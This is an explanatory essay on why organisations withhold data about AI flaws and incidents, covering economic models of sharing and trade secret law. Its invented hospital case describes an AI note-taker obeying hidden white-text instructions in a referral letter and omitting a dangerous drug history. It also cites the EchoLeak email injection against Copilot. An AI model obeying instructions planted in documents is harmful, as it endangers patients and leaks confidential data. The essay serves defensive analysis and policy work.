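# Why organisations withhold AI vulnerability data, and how the same failures are found again

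## What organisations know about AI failures and what they keep to themselves

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn how those systems fail from their own tests, from complaints, and sometimes when somebody gets hurt. Internal tickets, e-mails and server logs hold this information, and the organisation largely decides whether anyone outside sees it.

Many people who work on AI security think organisations share too little of what they know about AI failures. In a 2026 column for SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, two founders of AIUC wrote that when companies keep incidents to themselves, "everyone has to discover the same problems on their own". Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda based on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society, that what one organisation discovers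 often stays unknown to others until it recurs. Neither piece measures how often this happens. Measuring it requires some agreement on what the organisations know, which of them knows it, and what counts as discovering the same problem again.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses

A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows the violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a common reporting form for AI flaws, uses this broad definition and includes unwritten policies. Its wording closely follows an older definition of a software vulnerability, which *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) adopted for AI. "Vulnerability" here means only a flaw that someone could exploit to cause an incident. An incident is an event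 in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a policy violation. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not.

An invented case shows how the terms relate. A hospital uses an AI note-taker, which listens to consultations, reads the documents in the patient's file and drafts a note for the doctor to sign. An outside clinic that wants its patients seen sooner sends a referral letter. At the bottom, in white type on a white page, the clinic has told any program reading the letter to mark the case as urgent and leave out earlier treatment. The note-taker does both, so the note doesn't mention an earlier drug that made the patient seriously ill.

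Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An attacker puts instructions into material that a model should treat as information, and the model follows them. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same attack on hospitals, through imported clinical notes or outside documents. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents software for detecting such hidden text.

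The note-taker's readiness to follow instructions in a letter is a flaw, and it is also a vulnerability because the clinic can exploit it. If the doctor prescribes the drug and the patient falls ill, the hospital has an incident; if the doctor remembers the patient and corrects the note, it has a near miss. Strictly speaking, the near miss is an incident too, because the program violated a policy even though nobody was harmed. Official definitions differ on whether such events count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the public AI Incident Database accepts near harm, while the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm. Whether harm occurred hardly matters to another hospital trying to learn from the event, because the flaw and the traces it leaves are the same either way.

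### What a useful record contains

A report that says only that a hospital's note-taker left out a drug reaction is not much help to anyone else. To check its own system, another hospital needs to know which system and version failed, under what conditions, what the logs contain, what caused the failure and what fixed it. In the invented case, the hospital, the supplier that sells the note-taker and the developer of the underlying language model each hold part of this information.

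| Part of the record | Hospital | Software supplier | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | Product name and date of use | Product release and the model version behind it | Changes between model versions |
| Conditions | The letter, the patient's file, local settings | How the product feeds letters to the model | Weaknesses seen in testing |
| Logs | Draft note and signed note | The full text sent to the model, and what the filters did | Inputs and outputs, for as long as it keeps them |
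| Cause | Why the doctor missed the omission | Why hidden text got through | Why the model followed it |
| Fix | Stop importing letters | Strip out invisible text | Retrain the model or add safeguards |

The logs matter most for working out the cause. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that they cover each component's inputs and outputs: the user's request, the product maker's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), outside material such as the letter, the model's written reasoning and its final output. To rerun the failure, an investigator also needs the model's exact version and settings, such as the one that controls how random its answers are. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the version and access channel as well as the model's name, because the same model may reach a user through a website, a programming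 interface or another company's product.

Logs also expire. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing. A hospital has good reasons to want such an agreement, because it has to protect patient data. But if a doctor spots the omission two months later, the supplier may have the only full copy of the text the model read, or there may be no copy left, even though nobody decided to hide it.

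The hospital, the supplier and the developer cannot write a complete record of the failure alone. The hospital knows what happened to the patient but cannot tell whether the fault is in the supplier's software or the underlying model. The developer could investigate the model but may never learn that a patient was involved.

### Undetected, withheld or unusable

A failure can stay unknown to others for three reasons, and only one of them is withholding.

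The simplest reason an organisation shares nothing about an AI failure is that it hasn't noticed the failure and so has nothing to withhold. An AI-drafted note can read smoothly even when something is missing, and the doctor signs it with no reason to look for an omission. If the patient falls ill two weeks later and goes to a different hospital, the staff there see only a drug reaction. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an AI incident can be spread across several organisations, so that none of them sees the whole picture. Musser and colleagues, summarising a July 2022 workshop, add that spotting an attack on an AI system can take machine-learning expertise that many security teams may lack.

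An organisation can withhold a failure only once it knows about it. Suppose the hospital's IT department finds the white type, switches off letter imports and closes the ticket without telling anyone. The hospital is then withholding what it knows. If it tells the supplier instead, the supplier might strip invisible text from letters in its next release and mention only "improved document handling". The hospital has then shared what it knew, but the supplier is withholding it from its other customers and from the makers of rival products. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether an organisation shares information without asking with whom. Withholding also differs from the agreed delay in coordinated disclosure, where the finder tells the affected suppliers first and the public after a set time for repair.

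Outsiders cannot tell an undetected failure from a withheld one, because both are missing from public databases. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, notes of its own data that a vulnerability may not be publicly reported in a timely way either because the vendor quietly fixed it or because the attacker was never caught.

Organisations also share some failures in a form nobody can use. Suppose the hospital files a report reading "AI documentation error, medication history incomplete". No other hospital could tell from this that it should check its own letters. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns of information that arrives without context or clear relevance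 to the recipient's decisions, and of information that never reaches the people who need it because nobody has the job of receiving it.

These cases can overlap. EchoLeak, a real vulnerability in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot, worked much like the referral letter, in that hidden instructions in an e-mail could make the assistant leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. According to Ezell and colleagues, the public advisories described what happened but left out the sensitive details that would show how and why the assistant complied. If a company leaves out such details on purpose, it is withholding part of the record, though it may have a good reason, such as making the attack harder to copy. A company can also decide to keep no logs because they might surface in a lawsuit. It then really does detect nothing, but its motive is the same as that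 of a company that detects a failure and doesn't disclose it.

It matters to distinguish the three because they need different remedies. Legal protection for organisations that share does not help a hospital that never noticed its failure, and one that has decided to stay silent will not report just because the form is better.

### Finding the same flaw again

Rediscovery is when one party finds a flaw that another already knew about but had not shared. The word covers three rather different events.

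One consequence of withholding this information is that organisations repeat each other's investigations. A second hospital notices strange notes, and its IT staff spend three weeks tracing them to white type in letters, just as the first hospital's staff did in the spring.

Attackers can also rediscover flaws. The first hospital protected only itself, so the product still follows hidden instructions, and someone at another clinic tries the trick and finds that it works. The flaw was known but had not been fixed. Keeping it secret protected no one, but publishing it might have made things worse by saving the attacker the work of finding it. Telling other defenders carries different risks from telling the public, so the two decisions are separate.

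Most people have in mind a repeat incident, which has the same cause as an earlier incident at another organisation. For example, a third hospital learns about the white type only because a patient there gets the wrong drug.

Evidence about one of these questions is not evidence about the others. If two researchers report the same flaw within a week of each other, that shows different people can find it independently, but it doesn't show whether a hospital's silence has injured anybody.

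Rediscovery is also easy to confuse with a common cause, meaning a shared supplier, model or setting that produces the same failure at several organisations. Suppose the note-taker's supplier ships a faulty update on Monday night, and on Tuesday morning forty hospitals get notes without medication histories. None of these failures is a rediscovery, because nobody knew about the fault in time to give a warning. Now suppose the supplier had seen the fault a month earlier, at a hospital that was trying out the update, and kept quiet. The forty failures still have a common cause, but they are also repeat incidents, because the supplier knew early enough for a warning to help.

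A count of similar incidents therefore cannot settle the matter by itself. The count is also not well defined. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many separate deployments.

### Why AI differs from ordinary software

Much of this applies to any software. Ordinary programs also share components, and security professionals have long-established routines for dealing with their flaws. A public catalogue assigns identifiers to disclosed vulnerabilities, suppliers issue patches and customers install them. The workshop that Musser and colleagues reported on concluded that these routines are probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities. AI still strains them in several ways.

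Many organisations build on the same few models. A hospital's note-taker, a law firm's document reviewer and an insurer's claims assistant may all run on one developer's model and share its weaknesses. The law firm could learn something from the hospital's referral letter, but it is unlikely to see the hospital as a peer whose incidents it should follow.

A flaw may also transfer from one developer's model to a competitor's, so more organisations could use a warning about it. How often this happens is an empirical question, but there are reasons to expect limits. Musser and colleagues note that some vulnerabilities depend heavily on the training data, and that attacks and countermeasures may not carry over even between locally adapted versions of the same model. Some warnings will therefore reach organisations they do not apply to.

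The biggest difference is that there is often no patch to issue. Removing a flaw from a model may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its ordinary work, or may not be feasible. Musser and colleagues therefore expected operators to be more likely to leave systems with known vulnerabilities online and try to contain the risk. The note-taker's supplier can strip out white type, but the next letter might carry its instruction as an ordinary sentence in black type.

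The lack of a patch gives organisations reasons both to withhold a flaw and to disclose it. There is no obvious date after which publishing the flaw becomes safe, but each organisation also has to arrange its own protection, and cannot do so unless it knows about the flaw. Gekker and colleagues observe that a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months as models and their uses change, so delaying disclosure also does more harm.

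### The claim in four links

The claim that secrecy makes others rediscover AI failures at their own cost is really a chain of four claims:

1. The data exist: organisations hold records of flaws, incidents and near misses that would help others.
2. The organisations withhold those data from others who could use them.
3. Legal and commercial secrecy is one of the reasons.
4. Others fail, or repeat work, as a result.

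Testing whether the data exist requires finding organisations' internal records and checking whether they include versions, logs and causes. If most hospitals never notice such failures, or delete the logs within a month, the claim that they withhold the data fails because the data don't exist. Testing whether organisations withhold data requires comparing their records with what outsiders received. This is difficult because the people best placed to make the comparison are the ones who keep the records.

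The role of trade secrecy is harder to establish because organisations may have many other reasons to withhold data. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because others do not generally know it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) treats trade secrecy as a common argument against openness about algorithms and training data, but a log of a botched referral note is neither an algorithm nor training data. The hospital might keep quiet out of fear of a lawsuit, embarrassment or concern for the patient's privacy. It might also simply not know where to send a report. Gekker and colleagues favour this last kind of explanation and see the main obstacle as a lack of institutions and technical systems for sharing. Rule changes can help distinguish between these explanations. If organisations gain legal protection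 for sharing and still share no more than before, legal risk was probably not what held them back.

The last link is the claim that a warning would have prevented the later failure. Showing that one hospital stayed silent and another then had a similar failure is not enough to establish this. The third hospital would have had to receive the warning, understand it and act on it in time. Hospitals get a great many bulletins, and if the third hospital would have left a notice about white text in referral letters unread, the first hospital's silence did not harm the third hospital's patient.

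## Economic models of the decision to share or withhold

A hospital that finds hidden instructions in a referral letter could warn every other hospital that uses the same AI note-taker. The warning might spare each of them a three-week investigation or an injured patient, but the hospital that sends it gets none of those benefits. It pays for the staff time, gives useful evidence to the lawyer of any patient injured there, and may attract local press coverage. A software supplier that shares what it has learned also gives its rivals free help in fixing their products. Staying silent can therefore be a sensible choice even for a careful, honest organisation.

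Sharing in confidence reduces these costs but doesn't remove them, because confidential reports can leak. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) gives two examples involving CERT, a US government-sponsored centre that collects reports of software flaws. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, claiming that the centre had leaked the company's vulnerability reports to potential competitors. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in a Sun Microsystems package and posted the details to a public mailing list.

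### A game with ten firms

A hypothetical example shows why firms might all stay silent even when they would all gain from sharing. Ten firms use similar AI systems, and each has found one flaw that the others don't know about. A report of a flaw is worth b = $0.2 million to each firm that receives it. Sending one costs the sender c = $1 million in legal exposure, lost reputation and help to competitors.

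If all ten firms share, each receives nine reports worth $1.8 million in total and pays $1 million to share its own, for a net gain of $0.8 million. A firm that withholds while the other nine share gets the same reports and pays nothing, so it gains $1.8 million. If the other nine withhold, a firm that shares loses $1 million. Whatever the others do, a firm is $1 million better off withholding. All ten therefore withhold and gain nothing, although each would gain $0.8 million if they all shared.

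Cutting c to $0.3 million does not change a firm's choice. If every firm shared, each would now get $1.5 million, but a lone withholder would still get $1.8 million. A law that protects sharers from lawsuits lowers c, but in this game it has no effect on the choice unless it reduces c to zero. For some firms, c may already be zero because they gain something from their own report. For example, a hospital that tells its supplier about the white type might get a repaired product sooner.

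Giving the data only to contributors does change the choice. A withholder now gets nothing, so a firm should share whenever the reports it would receive are worth more to it than the cost of sharing its own. At c = $1 million, at least six other firms must share, because five reports would only cover the cost. At c = $0.3 million, two are enough. The cost reduction that made no difference before now makes an exchange much easier to start, because it needs three founding firms instead of seven.

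Even in a members-only exchange, if no firm is sharing, none has a reason to start, because a firm that shares alone loses its $1 million. Members also need to be able to recognise worthless reports. Otherwise a firm could file "AI documentation error, medication history incomplete" and receive nine good reports in return. A small clinic with no security staff has nothing to contribute, so it gets no warnings and its patients stay exposed.

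Firms that deal with each other for years might not need a formal rule, because they could cut off any firm that withheld data the year before. But they would first have to distinguish the firms that withheld data from those that detected nothing.

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) applies the collective action argument to AI developers. According to Avin and colleagues, reputational harm discourages a developer from sharing information about incidents, especially if it cannot trust competitors to share too. The paper condenses a longer report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which recommended that developers share more of this information.

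In the game above, a firm withholds even if it trusts the other nine completely. Trust matters if the damage to a firm's reputation from reporting depends on how many others report. A developer that publishes its incidents while nine competitors stay silent looks like the careless one, but if the nine publish, a silent developer may look worse. Silence and openness could then both be stable, and the difficulty would be moving from silence to openness. Avin and colleagues suggest starting with anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party, which would lower c while still letting the third party keep track of who had contributed.

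### What a late warning costs

The game treats b as fixed, but a warning loses value while it waits in somebody's inbox. Suppose N organisations use the same flawed system and each meets the failure at random, at a rate of λ per month. The first one affected warns the rest, who have all protected themselves after a delay of d months. During that delay each of the other N − 1 organisations has a probability of 1 − e^(−λd) of meeting the failure too. The expected number of incidents is therefore

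1 + (N − 1)(1 − e^(−λd))

Without sharing, all N organisations eventually have the incident. If each of 50 hospitals has it at a rate of 0.1 a month, a given hospital will have it after ten months on average, while the first case among the fifty will come after about six days.

| Delay after the first case | Incidents if every warned hospital acts | Incidents if half of them act |
|---|---|---|
| Three days | 1.5 | 25.7 |
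| One month | 5.7 | 27.8 |
| Six months | 23.1 | 36.6 |
| No warning | 50 | 50 |

A warning that takes six months still prevents more than half of the incidents, but one that takes a month prevents almost nine in ten. The last column relaxes the assumption that everyone who gets a warning acts on it. A one-month warning that half the hospitals ignore leads to more incidents than a six-month warning that everybody follows. Getting hospitals to read their bulletins may be worth more than getting the bulletins out faster.

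The delay includes the time to notice the failure, find its cause, decide to report it, pass the report on and install a fix. Legal deadlines cover only part of this time. EU data protection law allows 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authorities, and the NIS2 directive on network security also requires an early warning within 24 hours. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026), a review of 14 academic sources, finds that late reporting is still a systemic problem. A report made on time helps other organisations only once the authority forwards it.

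The formula also assumes that organisations meet the failure independently. A common cause, such as a faulty update, breaks this assumption, and then even an instant warning comes too late. When attackers are involved, the formula could err in either direction. Attackers might learn the technique from a leaked warning, which would raise λ for everyone who hasn't yet installed the fix. But Gal-Or and Ghose cite work by Schechter and Smith in which sharing deters attackers, which makes sense if a technique that might have worked fifty times now works only five or six times.

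The formula also gives a rough value for b. If the failure costs each victim $0.25 million, a warning is worth about $0.23 million to a hospital that acts on it if it arrives after a month, and about $0.14 million if it arrives after six months. The sender's cost stays the same, so slow channels make sharing even less worthwhile.

### Free-riding on a partner's security

In the ten-firm game, firms withhold because disclosure hurts them. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) shows that firms may withhold even when disclosure does them no direct harm. Its model leaves out lawsuits and embarrassment, and neither firm profits from the other's breach.

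Two firms choose how much to spend on security, x₁ and x₂. Each passes on a share θ, between 0 and 1, of what its spending teaches it, and this also protects the other firm. Firm 1 chooses its spending to minimise

P(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L₁ + x₁

where P is the probability of a breach and L₁ is what a breach would cost it. Firm 2 does the same.

In the simplest model, a dollar of shared security work replaces a dollar of the firm's own. Suppose two firms would each spend $10 million alone, and each shares half of what it learns. Each then spends $6.67 million and gets the other $3.33 million of protection from its partner's work. Both are as secure as before and spend a third less.

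In general, though, sharing can make breaches more or less likely, and Gordon and colleagues give an example of each. In the favourable example, the breach probability is 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)), where x is the firm's own spending and y is the partner's shared spending. With a loss of 100, a firm on its own would spend 9 and face a 10% chance of a breach. If the partner contributes 3, the firm spends 4 and the chance falls to 5%. In the unfavourable example, which uses a different formula, the firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 and the breach probability rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves 0.14 while its expected loss from breaches rises by less than 0.01.

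Gordon and colleagues prove that sharing always reduces the two firms' total costs, but that total includes harm to customers only to the extent that it costs the firms money. Sharing among hospitals could therefore save them money, and count as a success in the model, even if slightly more patients were harmed by leaks of their records.

All this assumes that somebody enforces the sharing. If each firm chooses how much to share (θ), the only equilibrium is that neither shares anything. When firm 1 shares more, firm 2 is better protected and spends less. Firm 2 then has less to pass on, so firm 1's costs go up. Expecting this, each firm keeps its findings to itself. Even under enforced sharing, each firm ignores how its spending benefits the other, so a little more spending by either would leave the pair better off.

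Gordon and colleagues suggest a fee to correct this. The exchange would charge each member for the other members' breach losses, minus a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if every firm behaved ideally. Each firm would then care about the others' losses as much as its own, and the payments would cancel out if all firms behaved ideally. But the exchange would have to verify every loss and know how spending affects each member's risk, and with that information it would have little need for members' reports.

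The prediction of zero sharing assumes that a partner's work replaces one's own. If shared information instead made further work more productive, the partner would spend more and the sharer would benefit. Gordon and colleagues mention this possibility but call it unrealistic. It seems more realistic for AI because, although a finished patch does replace work, many AI flaws have no patch. A hospital that learns about white type in letters knows what to test for, and may well test more than before because each hour of testing is now more likely to find something.

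### When competitors gain from sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose centred their model on competition, which Gordon and colleagues had deliberately left out. Two firms selling similar products first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. If shared information leaks, the firm that shared it loses customers. The benefit of sharing goes at first to the rival, whose customers feel safer knowing that their supplier learns from a competitor's experience.

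In this model, a firm can profit from sharing information even when doing so helps a rival sell more. A rival with more demand raises its price, which lets the firm that shared raise its own, so sharing softens price competition. Beyond a certain point, leaks drive away so many of the sharer's customers that it has to lower its price again. Each firm therefore shares only some of what it knows.

Sharing led firms to spend less in the two-firm model of Gordon and colleagues, but in Gal-Or and Ghose's model investment and sharing reinforce each other. Firms share more when they are larger, and also when their products are close substitutes, because price wars hurt them most in that case. Society gains overall, even though part of the firms' reward comes from higher prices, but firms still share less than would be best for society. An exchange that coordinated its members could improve on this,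 provided they didn't use the meetings to fix prices.

I would not read this as a discovery that competitors want to share, since the assumptions put much of the result in.

Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the first bit of disclosure raises demand by more than leaks cost the firm, so sharing a little is profitable. If a rival's openness doesn't reassure customers, neither firm shares anything. They also assume that firms share only true information. Their main example is an exchange of technology companies that included security vendors. Those vendors' corporate customers might well notice who belongs to the exchange, but a patient choosing a hospital is unlikely to ask whether it belongs to one.

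The prediction also changes when security costs grow with sales. Shared information then lowers the rival's cost for every unit it sells, the rival cuts its price, and both firms respond by sharing less. This may be the more realistic case for AI suppliers, because a filter that checks every incoming letter costs money each time it runs. Information that makes a competitor's filter cheaper to run also helps that competitor undercut the firm that shared it.

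*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) reviews several models that trace the difference to other causes. Liu and colleagues find that two firms share when the information they protect is complementary, roughly meaning that a thief gains most by stealing from both, but not when stealing from either would be enough. Hausken's model adds an attacker who plans ahead. In it, firms share more the more their security depends on each other, and share nothing if their security is independent. In the model of Khouzani and colleagues, firms pay to search for vulnerabilities, and they share what they find if security behaves like a common good.

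If these models are roughly right, two hospitals that use the same AI note-taker should share vulnerability data more readily than two companies competing to sell such tools. Both hospitals depend on the product, and neither loses much business when the other's copy becomes safer.

### Reporting to an authority under threat of audit

A government can also make reporting compulsory, but firms can still ignore the law. Laube and Böhme model a regulator that collects breach reports, passes on advice, audits firms that report nothing and fines those with an unreported breach.

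A firm that has found a breach can report it and bear the disclosure cost c. If it hides the breach, an audit comes with probability a, and the firm then pays both c and a fine S. Reporting is the cheaper option when c is no more than a(c + S), so the probability of an audit has to be at least

c / (c + S)

If disclosure costs $1 million and the fine is $1 million, a silent firm must face a 50% chance of an audit for reporting to be worthwhile. Raising the fine to $4 million lowers that to 20%. Cutting the disclosure cost to $0.3 million, with the fine still at $1 million, lowers it to 23%. Lowering the disclosure cost made no difference in the voluntary game, but under a reporting duty it lets the regulator carry out far fewer audits.

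In Laube and Böhme's model, an auditor who finds an unreported breach cannot tell whether the firm hid it or never noticed it, so the firm pays the same fine either way. Audits therefore burden honest firms too. Laube and Böhme illustrate their results with detection software that misses one breach in five. The regulator's best policy is to audit just often enough to make reporting worthwhile, or not at all. The law reduces total costs only if breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure costs little, firms detect most breaches and the authority turns reports into useful advice.

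AI would make at least two of the model's assumptions harder to meet. The model assumes that auditors find every breach, but an auditor who arrives after an AI developer has deleted its logs may find nothing. A hospital whose doctors sign smooth-looking notes also probably misses more than the one failure in five that the model allows for.

Fining firms for breaches they failed to notice gives them a reason to look. Using a companion model, Laube and Böhme (2015) find in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* that compulsory sharing makes firms spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, though some forms of enforcement can shift their priorities towards prevention. Extra detection might be a tolerable side effect for AI, where so much may go unnoticed. A law that fined only firms that knew about a breach would instead discourage detection, because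 a company could avoid the fine by keeping no logs.

### How large are b and c?

The conclusions of these models depend on what a report is worth and what it costs to send, but none of the models contains a measurement of either. If each report in the ten-firm game were worth $0.1 million to a recipient instead of $0.2 million, nine recipients would gain $0.9 million in total and the sender would lose $1 million. Withholding would then be better for the group as well as the sender, and a law that forced firms to share would waste money.

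One clue to the size of c comes from a study by Cavusoglu and colleagues, cited by Laube and Böhme, in which companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $21 million, far more than the invented $1 million. But the study measured public announcements of ordinary security breaches. A confidential warning about an AI flaw should cost less unless it leaks, and a public hospital has no share price.

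The value of b is harder to estimate because it depends on incidents that didn't happen. An estimate would require knowing how many recipients had the same flaw and would have been harmed without the warning.

Companies' behaviour doesn't reveal b or c either. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 InformationWeek magazine survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident. Fewer than 10% notified an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a body through which firms in the same sector exchange threat data. This is consistent with a high c, but also with a low b or with companies never having heard of an ISAC.

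The ten-firm game also shows why new legal protections are a weak test of whether legal risk explains withholding. Suppose lawsuits account for $0.7 million of the $1 million cost and a new law removes that part. All ten firms still withhold, and an observer might wrongly conclude that they had never worried about lawsuits. Real firms differ, so a few for whom lawsuits were the last obstacle would probably start to share. But an observer could infer little from a small response about how much the other firms had feared lawsuits.

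## How trade secret law and other legal rules discourage sharing

The cost of sending a warning (c in the ten-firm game) includes legal risk. A software supplier may fear losing a trade secret, and a hospital may fear being sued. These fears come from different laws, and a remedy for one does little about the other, although people tend to call both "confidentiality".

### The legal test

Under US federal law, almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions set out in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021). The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Before the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the second condition depended on what the public knew or could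 readily find out, not on what those people did. So if every security engineer knows about a flaw, patients' ignorance of it doesn't make it a trade secret.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, has a similar three-part test, which *The Trade Secrets Directive* (2024) sets out. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and the person who lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

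Lawmakers did not write these tests with records of AI failures in mind. The table below shows roughly how the tests' wording applies to the parts of such a record, though a court could disagree with any row.

| Item | Could it be a trade secret? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Very likely, unless the developer publishes them | They cost a lot to produce and would be valuable to rivals |
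| System prompt | Plausibly | Imitators could use it, but the claim weakens if users can easily get the model to reveal it |
| Training data | The collection plausibly, public documents in it no | Selecting and cleaning the data takes work that a rival could skip |
| Test results | Plausibly, for a supplier or developer | A rival could skip the same tests, but customers may be able to rerun the simple ones |
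| Attack log | In part | The attacker already knows the text of the attack, but the log may also contain the system prompt |
| Fix | It depends on the fix | A retraining method can stay secret, while customers can see that the product now ignores white type |

Other hospitals most need to know that this version of the note-taker follows instructions hidden in white text in referral letters, but the table leaves this out. The general technique is public, and any customer could check whether it works on this product in five minutes with a test letter, so the supplier would struggle to show that the answer is not readily ascertainable. A flaw that takes a skilled team four months to find is much easier to claim as a trade secret. Unfortunately, warnings about such flaws also save others the most work.

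The hospital's own trade secret claim looks weak, because its secrecy seems to have little commercial value. The hospital benefits from silence mainly by avoiding embarrassment and lawsuits, and it loses no business if the hospital in the next town spends three weeks less on an investigation. The hospital may still hold secrets that belong to the supplier, and it can't share those.

### Protecting knowledge of what does not work

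Suppose the supplier tries three filters against hidden text and only the third works. Its knowledge that the first two fail is negative know-how. Most US states have based their trade secret laws on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute. Ferzacca explains in *Transforming the Pile of Junk* (2020) that the Act's official comment extends protection to information with commercial value "from a negative viewpoint". The reasoning is that a rival who hires the supplier's engineer and goes straight to the third filter gets a head start.

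Lawyers differ on how firmly courts have accepted that knowledge of what failed can be a trade secret. Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025) describes a shift from excluding such knowledge to recognising it. Mar and Pardini (2022), in *Protecting “What Not to Do” as a Negative Trade Secret*, write that California generally protects it, but that courts find it hard to separate from an employee's general skill and experience, which the employer does not own. Another lawyer, Maxwell Pritt, thinks it is unclear under both California and federal law whether such knowledge can be a trade secret at all. He discusses the dispute over Uber's self-driving cars, in which the judge asked whether engineers really had to get lobotomies before starting their next job. Pritt takes the question to cover what had failed at the old employer as well as what had worked.

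Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*, facts an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, so leaving the documents behind is not a complete defence.

Critics of the doctrine have a good argument that an engineer can hardly avoid "using" a failure she remembers. If she knows that two filters don't work, she will skip them. Ferzacca, drawing on the legal scholar Charles Graves, argues that to be safe, the engineer would have to repeat each failed experiment at her new firm, and make it take as long and cost as much as before. Orly Lobel, another critic whom Ferzacca quotes, calls this "liability for not repeating past mistakes". Ferzacca adds that the doctrine makes experienced engineers less valuable to new employers than graduates who know nothing, and that it fits poorly with the usual purpose of intellectual property law, which is to encourage invention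 and spread knowledge.

IPWatchdog's *How to Change Jobs and Embrace Inefficiency* (2018) defends trade secret protection for knowledge of what failed, while accepting that others will waste effort repeating the failures. If a competitor could learn about every failed approach from a new hire, it would catch up without making the same investment or taking the same risk. Companies might then put less money into research that could fail.

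This is a reasonable defence when the rival pays for repeating the work, but it is weaker when the dead end is a safeguard that failed. A rival supplier that installs the first filter, believing that it works, will learn from its customers that it does not, and some of the harm will fall on their patients.

When an organisation steals a trade secret, US law counts the research costs it avoided as part of the secret's value to it. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, a court can fine the organisation up to $5 million or three times that value, whichever is greater. An individual can go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties are for deliberate theft for somebody's economic benefit, which is very different from a nurse warning a colleague at another hospital.

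### Independent discovery

Neither US nor EU law stops a rival from finding the same thing on its own. The US definition of "improper means" excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering. The Directive's article on the *Lawful acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets* likewise permits independent discovery or creation. A second supplier that builds the two useless filters and finds that they fail has no legal obligation to the first. It may also claim the result as its own trade secret.

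Trade secret law is designed to allow rediscovery. It bars a company from taking knowledge of a failure from the first firm without permission, but lets it find the same failure independently, which takes more work. A patent, by contrast, requires the inventor to publish. Trade secret law may also discourage companies from accepting confidential reports, because a supplier can more easily prove it found a filter independently if it never received such a report about its rival's filter.

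Ferzacca sides with the critics but reports an argument that trade secret law increases sharing overall. A firm that can sue over misuse can show its findings to a partner under contract instead of keeping everything secret. Without that protection, firms might tell each other even less. Ferzacca's own proposal relies on such contracts and would leave the law unchanged. Rival firms working on a common problem would pool their failed attempts through a central body, with rules against free-riding and misuse.

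*Spill Your Trade Secrets* (2017) describes engineers at competing firms who freely exchanged know-how about steam engines. However, telling a competitor how to get more power out of an engine is different from telling them how your product injured somebody.

Another proposal, from Hrdy and Lemley's *Abandoning Trade Secrets* (2021), is that once a company has abandoned a secret, the people who know it, usually employees or contractors, should be free to disclose or use it. This could help if a supplier withdraws its note-taker and closes the project. But abandonment is hard to define for negative know-how, such as the knowledge that a filter failed, because nobody uses the failed filter in the first place and the knowledge can stay valuable for years.

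### Publication, contracts and exceptions

Trade secret protection lasts only as long as the information stays secret. If the supplier publishes its filter design online, it loses the protection and can't regain it by deleting the page. Sending the design to five rivals who have signed a confidentiality agreement normally preserves the protection, because the agreement counts as a reasonable measure to keep the design secret. E-mailing it to fifty hospitals without such an agreement is much riskier. A cautious lawyer will want the agreements signed first, which delays sharing, and the fifty-hospital example showed how much harm even a month's delay can do.

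Some AI flaws are also hard to describe without revealing something secret. With ordinary software, the finder can often share just the faulty piece of code. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue in *Position* that nobody yet has a straightforward way to share or reproduce an AI vulnerability without disclosing the data or the model, and they list intellectual property among the unresolved obstacles to reporting. Their argument seems right for a flaw caused by a few poisoned documents in the training data, but less so for the referral letter, because anyone with the letter and a copy of the product can reproduce the failure without seeing the weights.

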